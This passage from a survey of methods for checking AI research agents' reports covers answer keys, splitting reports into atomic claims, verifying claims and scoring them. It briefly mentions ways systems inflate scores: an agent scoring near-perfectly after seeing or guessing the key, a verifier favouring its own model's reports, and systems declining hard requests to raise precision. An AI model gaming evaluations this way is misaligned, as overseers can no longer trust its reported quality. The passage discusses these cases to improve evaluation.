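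Using the same model to write the reports and the answer key can also distort the ranking of systems. Ten RAGTIME runs used CRUCIBLE, which was built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model family. When DoGMaTiQ used Llama instead of Claude to write the keys, those ten runs scored much higher than their marks on the human-written keys would suggest. Tau with the ranking from the human-written keys was 0.734 for Claude's keys but 0.319 for Llama's. Against fully human scoring, however, both sets of keys had a tau of 0.505, and Claude's did clearly better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. DoGMaTiQ expects that a Claude-based version of CRUCIBLE would have an unfair advantage on Claude's keys. Using a different model for the key therefore helps only if the person doing the checking knows which model wrote the report.

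### Leaving the choice of facts to people

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Laura Dietz, proposes that people decide which facts matter and models only match them. Dietz objects to having people correct a model's draft, because they may approve whatever it suggests. In the prototype, an expert reads reports in random order with the systems' names removed, highlights important passages or writes notes, and sorts the resulting nuggets into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". A model helps only after that, by turning each note into a clear question.

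In one example, an expert notes that the popularity of avocados has led to more crime in Mexico, and the model turns this into a question about how global demand for avocados has contributed to crime there. The expert can edit the wording and see which sentences in the reports would match it, since it may be so narrow that it matches nothing or so broad that it matches every report. The expert can also check whether an "avoid" nugget lowers the scores of the right reports.

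The proposal deals with only part of the problem. An expert who finds nuggets by reading systems' reports may miss whatever every system missed, as TREC's assessors could when they worked from pooled answers. Adjusting a question until the model finds the right sentences could also tailor the key to that model. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no experiments on whether it produces better keys or catches more errors.

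Other studies give some support for having people choose the nuggets. At TREC 2024, human-edited keys brought the model's rankings of individual answers closer to the assessors', although some of that gain came from the model and the assessors using the same key. The distortion from Llama's keys also shows that results can be skewed when a model writes both the key and the reports.

The evidence for leaving the matching to a model is weaker. At RAGTIME and NeuCLIR, even when people had written the keys, the model disagreed with the assessors mainly about matching and citations, which are the tasks Dietz's proposal would give it. CRUCIBLE's near-perfect scores also came from human-written keys, so having a person write the key doesn't protect the evaluation once the agent has seen the key or can guess it.

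Keeping the key secret is hard for a public benchmark but easy for someone checking a single report. The Elmford engineer can write the key before the agent starts work and never show it to the agent. A single report also needs much less matching. A benchmark with 45 runs, 56 topics and 14 nuggets per topic needs about 35,000 verdicts, so a model has to do most of the matching. A single report needs about 14, and the engineer could review every one. Reviewing only the nuggets that the model marks as missing would be risky, because the models at TREC 2024 and RAGTIME erred in opposite directions. One rejected many matches that the assessors accepted, and the other accepted matches that they rejected.

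## Splitting the report itself into checkable claims

An answer key shows what a report leaves out, but not whether the report's other claims are true. To verify those, a checker first has to list them. TREC's assessors had found making such lists unworkable by 2003, and it stayed slow and expensive until language models could draft them.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a standard procedure. They asked three AI systems for short biographies and had one of them, OpenAI's InstructGPT, break the texts into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. People corrected how the texts had been split, and other people checked the facts against Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography. At the same rate per word, a 5,000-word report would cost roughly $130 to $180. The researchers then automated both the splitting and the checking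 and ran them on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 by hand.

ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one verdict per sentence would have hidden which facts were supported. At that density, a report of 250 sentences would contain 1,100 claims. But the count depends on the method as well as the text. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted only 2.1 claims per sentence from biographies, 2.3 from text in the style of recent non-fiction books, and 0.9 from answers to everyday ChatGPT prompts. The last two rates would mean about 580 and 230 claims for a report of that length.

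### Which sentences contain something to check

Reports also contain advice, opinions and sentences that only guide the reader through the text. No source can confirm "Councils should cherish their bridges", so a splitter that turns it into a claim will lower the report's score for no good reason. FActScore's prompt extracts everything, which does little harm in a biography. But when Song and colleagues tried SAFE, a later program that reuses the prompt, on other kinds of text, it produced claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number".

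The VeriScore method extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, along with any details needed to identify it. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. This may overstate VeriScore's advantage, because a missing claim is harder to notice than a silly one.

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured how often extraction methods miss sentences that contain factual claims, using Microsoft Copilot answers in which people had labelled those sentences. VeriScore extracted something from only 68% of them. DnD extracted something from almost all of them, but also from 97% of the sentences with nothing to check. Claimify, their own method, extracted something from 94% of the sentences with a factual claim and 12% of those without one.

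Claimify first decides whether to keep a sentence, drop it or rewrite it without the uncheckable parts. Then it looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle the question, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This keeps it from extracting a claim the writer never made, but it also leaves the vaguest sentences in a report unchecked. Listing those sentences for a person to read would be more useful to an overseer.

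People need practice at this too. Agreement among the three annotators who labelled the Copilot answers rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 in their first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements.

### How finely to cut

Suppose an agent writes: "The Elmford footbridge opened in 1968, is 40 metres long, hangs from steel cables and carried 900 people a day." The first three details are right, but the bridge carried only 90 people a day.

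| How the splitter cuts the sentence | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim for each detail | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Year with length, cables with foot traffic | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| No cut | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence and the evidence are the same each time. A splitter that added "Elmford has a footbridge" and "The footbridge has a length" would raise the score to 5/6. More generally, if each detail in a report is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and each claim combines $m$ details, the expected precision is

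$$p^m.$$

With $p$ at 0.9, a report scores 90% when each claim has one detail, 81% with two and 66% with four. Scores from different splitters are therefore not comparable, and a pass mark means little unless the splitter is specified. The number of failed claims is steadier, since it is one in every row of the table, but only the finest split shows the council which detail is wrong.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran six splitters on the same biographies. Depending on the splitter, they got an average of 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography that matched what the text said, and the biographies' factual scores changed too. The finest splitter gave lower scores than most of the others, which the formula would not predict. Repetition may be part of the reason, because some splitters build up a claim one detail at a time and count its safest parts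 repeatedly. For example, SAFE turned one statement into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best, and it is one of the best in the world. If only the last were false, the statement would still score 3/4.

Cutting too finely also separates facts from the details that qualify them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore treats this as one claim, so a wrong year would reduce the sentence's score to 0. TriQua keeps the parts together while the verifier checks them but scores the population, the date and the exclusion separately, so a wrong year would only lower it to 2/3. It also counts repeated parts only once. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human ones by about 0.08 on average, compared with about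 0.09 for VeriScore. However, the human scores came from FActScore's atomic facts, so the comparison favours methods that count in small units.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complex sentences. Its program maps how a sentence connects people, places and things. If the map falls into separate pieces or contains a long chain, the program checks each connection separately. Otherwise, it checks the sentence as a whole. The Elmford sentence would probably count as simple, because every detail attaches directly to the footbridge. The council would then learn that something in the sentence is wrong, but not which detail.

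### How much context to restore

Most splitters also rewrite claims so that each makes sense on its own, which researchers call decontextualisation. FActScore's splitter didn't, so it produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game."

A name may not be enough to identify someone either. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" could pass because of a page about an athlete with the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" would expose the mix-up. But adding her date of birth and club as well could make a correct claim about her fail just because a source didn't mention her birthday. Gunjal and Durrett recommend adding as little as possible and choosing details that many sources would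 confirm.

They tested both kinds of error. For excess context, they took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generated articles that confirmed the original claim but left out something the rewriting had added. They concluded that needless additions could cause problems for 1.7% of claims with one rewriting prompt and 9.6% with another. For missing context, they used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. An automatic verifier reached the right verdict from the right person's page for 68.7% of the bare claims and 74.7% of those rewritten by their method. A prompt that simply asked for context did slightly better, at 76.2%, but in a hand check of only 25 claims, it added too much to 56% of them, compared with 24% for their method.

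Metropolitansky and Larson argue that context missing from a claim matters only if adding it would change the verdict. A claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount is safe, because only one court fits. "John Smith supports government regulations" is risky if Smith was talking about electric vehicles, because a search might find him opposing regulation of AI. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, they wrote a version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the results. The verdicts differed for about one claim in eight with every method they tried, though chance variation in the searches may have caused some of the differences.

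Another 7% to 10% of claims were supported, but by evidence that did not support the fuller version. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a splitter reducing a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a different Miller, who designs buildings, would support that claim. The verdict might still be right, but the evidence for it would be about the wrong person.

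Restoring context can also insert a wrong detail. If "it opened in 1968" follows a sentence about both the footbridge and the railway station, the splitter may wrongly take "it" to mean the station. Claimify puts the text it infers in square brackets so readers know to be careful with it. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from source documents and stores each rewritten claim next to the exact words it came from. Storing a report's claims in the same way would let a person see whether a mistake came from the agent or the splitter.

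### One sentence at a time or the whole report

A model that splits a long text in one go may merge or skip facts, but one that sees a single sentence at a time may misread it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the bullet point "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or something a company has done, depending on how the list begins.

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared splitting AI answers about videos sentence by sentence with splitting the whole answer at once, and scored the results against lists of facts written by people. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, splitting by sentence scored 81.8 out of 100 and splitting the whole answer scored 80.1. The gap was wider for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 81.0 against 77.8. Restoring context in a separate step before splitting also worked better than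 doing both at once. The scores measure word overlap with the human-written lists, so they don't show which method would catch the most errors.

The answers in that study were much shorter than a research report, where a term on page 20 may depend on a definition on page 2. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise research reports, gives the model the whole report with one section highlighted and prompts it to extract claims only from that section. This lets the model look up definitions elsewhere in the report, but it has to reread the whole report for every section.

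### Carrying the citations over

Each claim needs its citations so that the verifier can open the right source. Wan and colleagues copy all of a sentence's citations to every claim from it, which loses no citations but can pair a claim with the wrong source. Suppose a sentence reports the corrosion in the Elmford footbridge and the cost of repairs, and cites the inspection for the first and a builder's quote for the second. Copying gives four pairs of claim and source, of which only two match. A measure of whether each citation is relevant would therefore give the sentence 0.5, even though it was cited perfectly.

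*RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool for scientific manuscripts that ties each citation to the words it covers, so the quote would be attached only to the cost. A splitter can draw that boundary too tightly. Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, and a splitter that attaches it only to the last sentence will make the earlier sentences look uncited.

Models make mistakes even when they only have to copy citations. The best model Wan and colleagues tested attached the right list of citations to 86.4% of claims, so about one claim in seven would go to the verifier with a missing or extra source.

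Claims without a citation should stay on the list. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* prompts the model to return them with an empty list of sources. A splitter that kept only cited claims would have dropped the KPMG report's claim about the Emirates "chatbot".

### Testing a splitter

Researchers look for four qualities in a set of claims. Each claim should follow from the text (faithfulness), make sense on its own, and state only one thing (atomicity). Together, the claims should capture everything checkable in the text (coverage).

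A faithful splitter preserves the report's errors. Wanner and colleagues use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A good splitter has to produce the false claim that Babbage was French, and must not produce the claim that he was an engineer, because the sentence doesn't mention it. A model that knows the facts may correct errors as it splits. If it changed the Elmford report's 900 people a day to 90, the verifier would approve a number the report never gave.

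To compare splitters, Wanner and colleagues counted the faithful claims each produced per biography. The finest-grained splitter, which used examples the researchers had split by hand, averaged 43.5 claims, of which 1.2 were unfaithful. Another splitter relied on grammatical analysis, and 86% of its claims were faithful. It produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding unfaithful claims before verification so that the splitter's mistakes don't count against the agent.

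Metropolitansky and Larson tested faithfulness, coverage and context separately, using GPT-4o both to run every method and to judge the results. When they checked verdicts by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 75 of 80 for faithfulness and 97% for coverage.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
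| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful, but they left out 44% of the checkable details. A report's precision is calculated only from the extracted claims, so it would not reflect these omissions. Claimify did well on all three tests, though its developers designed the tests and used only one set of answers.

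*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a small hand check. Of 410 claims from 15 AI responses, all but one were faithful and 96.8% could stand alone. The checkers found only three missing claims. The responses answered factual prompts, and such answers are probably easier to split than a report full of arguments and comparisons.

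Counting faithful claims has a loophole, because a splitter can raise its total by paraphrasing. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, adds a measure of variety, which groups overlapping claims and calculates the entropy

$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C),$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in group $C$. Using natural logarithms, four distinct claims score 1.39. If two of them say the same thing, the score falls to 1.04, and a single claim scores 0. Variety can't serve alone either, since random claims are varied, so Huang combines it with faithfulness and coverage. A splitter that returned the original sentence would do perfectly on those two and get nothing for variety.

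Huang trained a small model to make the underlying judgements. It was right 99.1% of the time on test data made the same way as its training data, but only 83.3% and 72.0% of the time on two standard sets of sentence pairs, where ready-made models mostly scored above 90%. Its judgements may therefore be less reliable on reports that don't resemble the Wikipedia summaries it was trained on. Huang also used the three measures as a reward for training a splitter, so the splitter could learn from any such errors.

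### Fitting the splitter to the verifier

Claims can pass all these tests and still be the wrong size for the verifier. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small splitter with both in mind. It first learned from a larger model's examples. Then it earned rewards for correct formatting, for claims that met a checklist of good qualities, and for leading a particular verifier to the right verdict. If the verifier gives the claims an average probability $\bar{p}$ of being supported, and the true label $\ell$ is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 otherwise, the last reward is

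$$1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2.$$

The table compares the splitters by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported text, averaged over six tests.

| Splitter | Average number of claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.9 |

DyDecomp used only the verifier's confidence to learn when to split text, and it hardly split any. On long Copilot answers, the verifier using DyDecomp approved 94% of supported answers but caught only 8% of unsupported ones. An overseer relying on it would get confident verdicts on nearly all reports but miss most of the bad ones.

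Magomere and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they removed the examples and the checklist from their training. The splitter made fewer splits and did better on text like its training data, but did worse than an untrained version on a different dataset. The verifier's approval alone is a poor guide, because a vague or bundled claim may be easier to approve.

### Whether "atomic" has a stable meaning

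Magomere and colleagues treat the right size for a claim as whatever suits the verifier. Wanner and colleagues looked for a more principled answer in Bertrand Russell's philosophy, in which an atomic fact gives one property of a thing or one relation between things. They combined this with a theory from linguistics that treats events as things too. "The council closed the bridge in April" then becomes

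$$\exists e\,[\text{closing}(e) \wedge \text{agent}(e, \text{council}) \wedge \text{object}(e, \text{bridge}) \wedge \text{time}(e, \text{April})].$$

Under this theory, "The council closed the bridge in April" splits into four claims: there was a closing, the council did it, the bridge was what closed, and it happened in April. This gives a splitter a rule to follow, but someone still has to decide whether a detail such as a date counts as one fact or several. None of the six splitters, including the one based on this theory, divided the date of Alfred Hitchcock's death into day, month and year.

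Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that there is a natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but it also contains "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They left atomicity out of their tests for this reason, and because earlier studies had not found that finer claims consistently improve fact-checking.

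Detailed instructions don't guarantee consistent splitting either. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote guidelines for splitting German administrative documents and revised them several times. Two people independently split three of the documents, and seven language models split 800 using the same guidelines. Agreement varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. They differed over how to divide sentences with "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every claim it applies to. Even "The dog was brown and very tall" could be two facts or three. The human sample was tiny and the models are now old, but better models would not remove the ambiguity in the word "atomic".

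The size of a claim is therefore a convention, and a checker can choose a size that suits the job. If the council wants to compare reports from two agents, it should use the same splitter for both and keep the lists of claims, so that anyone who questions a score can see which claims it was based on.

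## Verifying the claims and scoring the report

For each claim on the splitter's list, the verifier finds evidence, compares the claim with it and gives a verdict. The verdict is usually "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence", though many programs merge the last two. The verdicts are then combined into a score.

The simplest score is precision, the share of claims that pass. Some studies instead pass a text only if every claim passes, which magnifies the effect of the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless text of 20 claims will fail 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and almost every flawless report of 250 claims will fail.

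### Truth, cited support and retrieved support

People often confuse three questions about a claim: whether it is true, whether its cited source supports it, and whether any source the verifier can find supports it. Suppose the agent that wrote the Elmford report took its figure of 900 people a day from a newspaper that misprinted the council's count of 90. Suppose it also cited the inspection file for the year the bridge opened, although the file doesn't give the year.

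| Claim | True? | Does the cited source support it? | Does any source that a search finds support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs would cost £400,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| About 900 people a day crossed the bridge | no | yes | yes, the newspaper |
| The bridge opened in 1968 | yes | no | yes, a local history |

A verifier that checks the citations accepts the false traffic figure and rejects the correct year. A verifier that searches the web confirms the year, but it rejects the traffic figure only if it also finds the council's count and trusts that count over the newspaper.

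Min and colleagues define precision relative to a source the reader trusts, which avoids the question of whether each fact is true. Their definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but a report on a contested policy that draws on conflicting sources does not.

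### How people and models judge citations

The TREC 2024 RAG track provides the largest comparison of human and model verdicts on citations. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judge whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. They collected about 10,900 human verdicts on 45 runs and 36 topics. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the budget covered checking only the first. A sentence whose evidence was in the second passage could therefore count as unsupported.

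For 22 topics the assessors worked from scratch. For the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own.

| Condition | Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Assessors | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| From scratch | GPT-4o | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Model's verdict shown | Assessors | 44% | 26% | 31% |
| Model's verdict shown | GPT-4o | 49% | 32% | 19% |

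GPT-4o's verdicts matched the assessors' 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch and 72% when they saw the model's answer. Given the shares in the table, about 34% and 35% would match by chance, so the chance-corrected agreement is roughly 0.33 and 0.57. The increase could mean that seeing the model's verdict helped assessors avoid mistakes, or that they deferred to it. GPT-4o was also about half as likely as the unaided assessors to find no support at all. Auto-ARGUE was similarly lenient at RAGTIME a year later.

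Thakur and colleagues scored whole answers by giving 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial support. Precision divides the points by the number of citations, and recall divides them by the number of sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation earns 1.5 points, so its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The rankings of the runs agreed well on these measures, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

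Another person carefully reassessed 537 pairs to find out who was right when GPT-4o and the original assessors disagreed. This judge agreed more with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). In one case, a passage quoted a source who called Taylor Swift "way less naive" after a break-up, and the answer said she had become less naive and more discerning. The assessor found no support and GPT-4o found partial support, which seems the better verdict. Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. But both kappas are low, and one more person's opinion does not settle which verdicts were correct. The result is better evidence that the original human verdicts contain many errors than that GPT-4o's verdicts are right.

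### FActScore's biographies

In the FActScore study, Min and colleagues had freelancers check each claim against all of Wikipedia, not just a cited source. The claims covered 183 subjects, from the famous to the obscure. Two freelancers independently checked a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system wrote them.

| System | Requests answered | Claims supported |
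|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 71.5% |

These scores exclude biographies that a system declined to write, so a system can raise its score by declining the hard ones. ChatGPT's precision ranged from about 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned.

PerplexityAI came closest to a modern research agent, because it searched the web and cited what it found. Its citations didn't indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims. Sentences in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Wikipedia contradicted another seven only by implication, because the relevant pages didn't mention something they should have mentioned if it were true. Five claims were subjective and one was irrelevant. The other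 four were mistakes by the annotators or by Wikipedia. A failed claim is therefore worth checking again, since it may not be an error.

The researchers' automatic verifier retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a model judge each claim against them. They report that it estimates a system's score to within two percentage points. An accurate total can hide wrong verdicts on individual claims, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. A program that guessed at random would score every system at about 50%, which is 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score. The best version of the verifier varied by system, and one was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. With ChatGPT as the verifier, the verdicts on individual claims were more accurate, but the totals were often worse because most of its mistakes were wrong approvals.

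### Searching the web

A checker that uses only one Wikipedia page rejects claims whose evidence is elsewhere. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't include this, but the film's page does.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), searches Google instead. It splits the text into claims, rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards irrelevant ones, and runs up to five searches on each remaining claim before giving a verdict. The same paper introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers on 38 topics.

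SAFE's developers compared its verdicts with those that FActScore's freelancers had already given on about 16,000 claims. They matched on 72% of the claims. The developers then took 100 of the disagreements at random, researched the answers themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. If that sample is typical and every shared verdict is correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of the claims and the freelancers on at most 79%. But nobody rechecked the shared verdicts, and some of them may be wrong. The freelancers had also looked only in Wikipedia, while SAFE and its developers could use the whole web, so some of SAFE's advantage comes from having more evidence rather than from judging the same evidence better.

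A later test removed that difference. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies, and took the majority verdict as correct. They compared FActScore and SAFE with their own program, BAFE, which checks each claim against Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search if it fails.

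| Program | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

BAFE did better than SAFE with far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page gives more context than snippets from search results, and that repeated searches mostly return duplicates and distractions.

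They then used BAFE to measure how accuracy changes with length. The precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Min and colleagues had found more errors towards the end of each biography, and thought that early errors might cause later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by putting false details into the opening sentence. The rest of the biography was just as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. They conclude that a model first uses the facts it has learned best, then less certain ones. GPT-4o was writing from memory, so an agent that looks up its facts may not show the same decline. Even so, someone who checks only the opening pages of a report could overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

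### Results on longer answers

Wang and colleagues tested ElementCheck, the program that examines only complex sentences in detail, on harder material than biographies. They assembled 5,020 sentences from 380 AI responses that averaged 465 words. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported sentences that the program passes and the share of unsupported sentences that it catches, so a program that approves everything gets 50%.

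| Version | Plain accuracy | Supported sentences passed | Unsupported sentences caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one search | 79.3% | 94.5% | 16.1% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, second search for unclear parts | 81.7% | 88.9% | 52.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, second search only in complex sentences | 80.6% | 86.5% | 56.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.1, second search only in complex sentences | 69.5% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

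The version in the first row misses five out of six unsupported sentences. Its plain accuracy is still respectable because most sentences in the test are supported, so a lenient verifier is usually right. GPT-5.1 catches four out of five unsupported sentences, but it also rejects a third of the supported ones, which someone then has to reread. The second search made the largest difference. Giving the verifier twice as many results from the first search, or longer extracts from the pages, lowered balanced accuracy.

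ElementCheck's best version had a balanced accuracy of 70.4% and gave a verdict on 93.6% of sentences, averaged over this dataset and two scientific ones. BAFE's 89.3% is not directly comparable, because it measures plain agreement rather than balanced accuracy and comes from short biographies. None of these studies used the strongest current models, so a verifier could probably do better now.

### Balancing precision with a target number of facts

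Precision alone rewards a system for writing little. SAFE's developers therefore proposed a score called F1@K, which Song and colleagues also use. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in a text, $U$ the number of unsupported ones, and $K$ the number of supported claims that a reader wants. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+U}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K},$$

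and the score is 0 if no claim has support.

With $K$ = 100, a text with 80 supported and 20 unsupported claims has a precision and recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.80. A text with 20 supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. With $K$ = 20, the short text scores 1 and the long one 0.89, because both have at least as many supported facts as the reader wanted and differ only in precision. The two texts tie when $K$ is 25.

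The choice of $K$ can therefore decide which text scores higher. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that the formula needs $K$ because nobody can usually list every fact that an ideal long answer would contain. Where the writer has a fixed list of facts to include, $K$ can be the length of that list. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims across all the answers they are comparing, so the same answer can score lower when other systems write longer ones.

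This recall is much cruder than recall against an answer key, because any supported claim counts towards $K$. A report with a hundred correct statements about the history of the Elmford footbridge would get full marks without mentioning the damaged pier.

### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

All this assumes that a verifier does better with small claims than with whole passages. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the main argument for this. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of a statement and contradicts the third, the support can cause a verifier to overlook the contradiction. Checking the third part separately prevents the support for the other two from affecting the result.

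*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) offers some evidence for this from summaries of news articles. A small model that compared each whole summary with its article caught 52% of the faulty summaries, and 83% of its warnings were correct. The paper's program, HallDetect, uses the same model to check each claim against sections of the article in five sizes, and flags the summary if any claim fails. Its best version caught 96% of the faulty summaries, but only 64% of its warnings were correct.

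HallDetect divides both the article and the summary, and Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also flags a whole summary if one claim is bad, which raises the number of warnings however accurate the verdicts are. A method that splits nothing, and only measures how far a summary differs from five others written by a model, caught 99.7% of flawed summaries, and 57% of its warnings were correct. On summaries of dialogue, at most 22% of HallDetect's warnings were correct.

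Other studies found little or no benefit from splitting claims. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting hardly changed GPT-4's results, had mixed effects on specialised verifiers, and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, because some questions concerned side issues and led to faulty reasoning. The splitting was also redundant, because having the model try several lines of reasoning already covered the different aspects of a claim.

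In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain the conflicting results by varying the texts, splitters and verifiers. The table shows some of the balanced accuracies they reported.

| Text | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
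| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ the complexity of the original text and $k_d$ that of the pieces. Let $e_r$ be the chance that poor search results spoil the verdict on the whole text, and $E$ the combined chance of error from splitting it and running a search for every piece. Splitting helps if

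$$A(k_d)(1 - E) > A(k_o)(1 - e_r).$$

Suppose that $e_r$ is 0.05 and $E$ is 0.15. A weak verifier that correctly judges 60% of whole passages and 75% of single claims improves from 0.57 to 0.64. A strong one that correctly judges 85% and 90% gets worse, from 0.81 to 0.77, because simpler text helps it less while the extra errors hurt it just as much.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues built passages of one to nine sentences from Copilot answers and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of pieces. For single sentences, the verifier's F1 score fell steadily, from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. In general, the best number of pieces was no higher than the number of sentences, whereas FActScore's method produces four or more claims per sentence.

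The distinction between strong and weak verifiers is less clear than this explanation suggests. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three, gained two points of balanced accuracy on ChatGPT answers with VeriScore's splitter, although its F1 score fell. The quality of the splits also matters. After a model revised FActScore's splits to fix faults such as repetition and missing context, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the same answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly better than with no splitting.

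Newer splitters may make fewer serious mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, found faults in 11 of the 120 splits it examined. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by only 0.006. A badly chosen splitting scheme can still lower accuracy. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that this happened when claims were forced into fixed slots such as who, what and when, and that using ordinary atomic claims instead recovered most of the loss on short claims.

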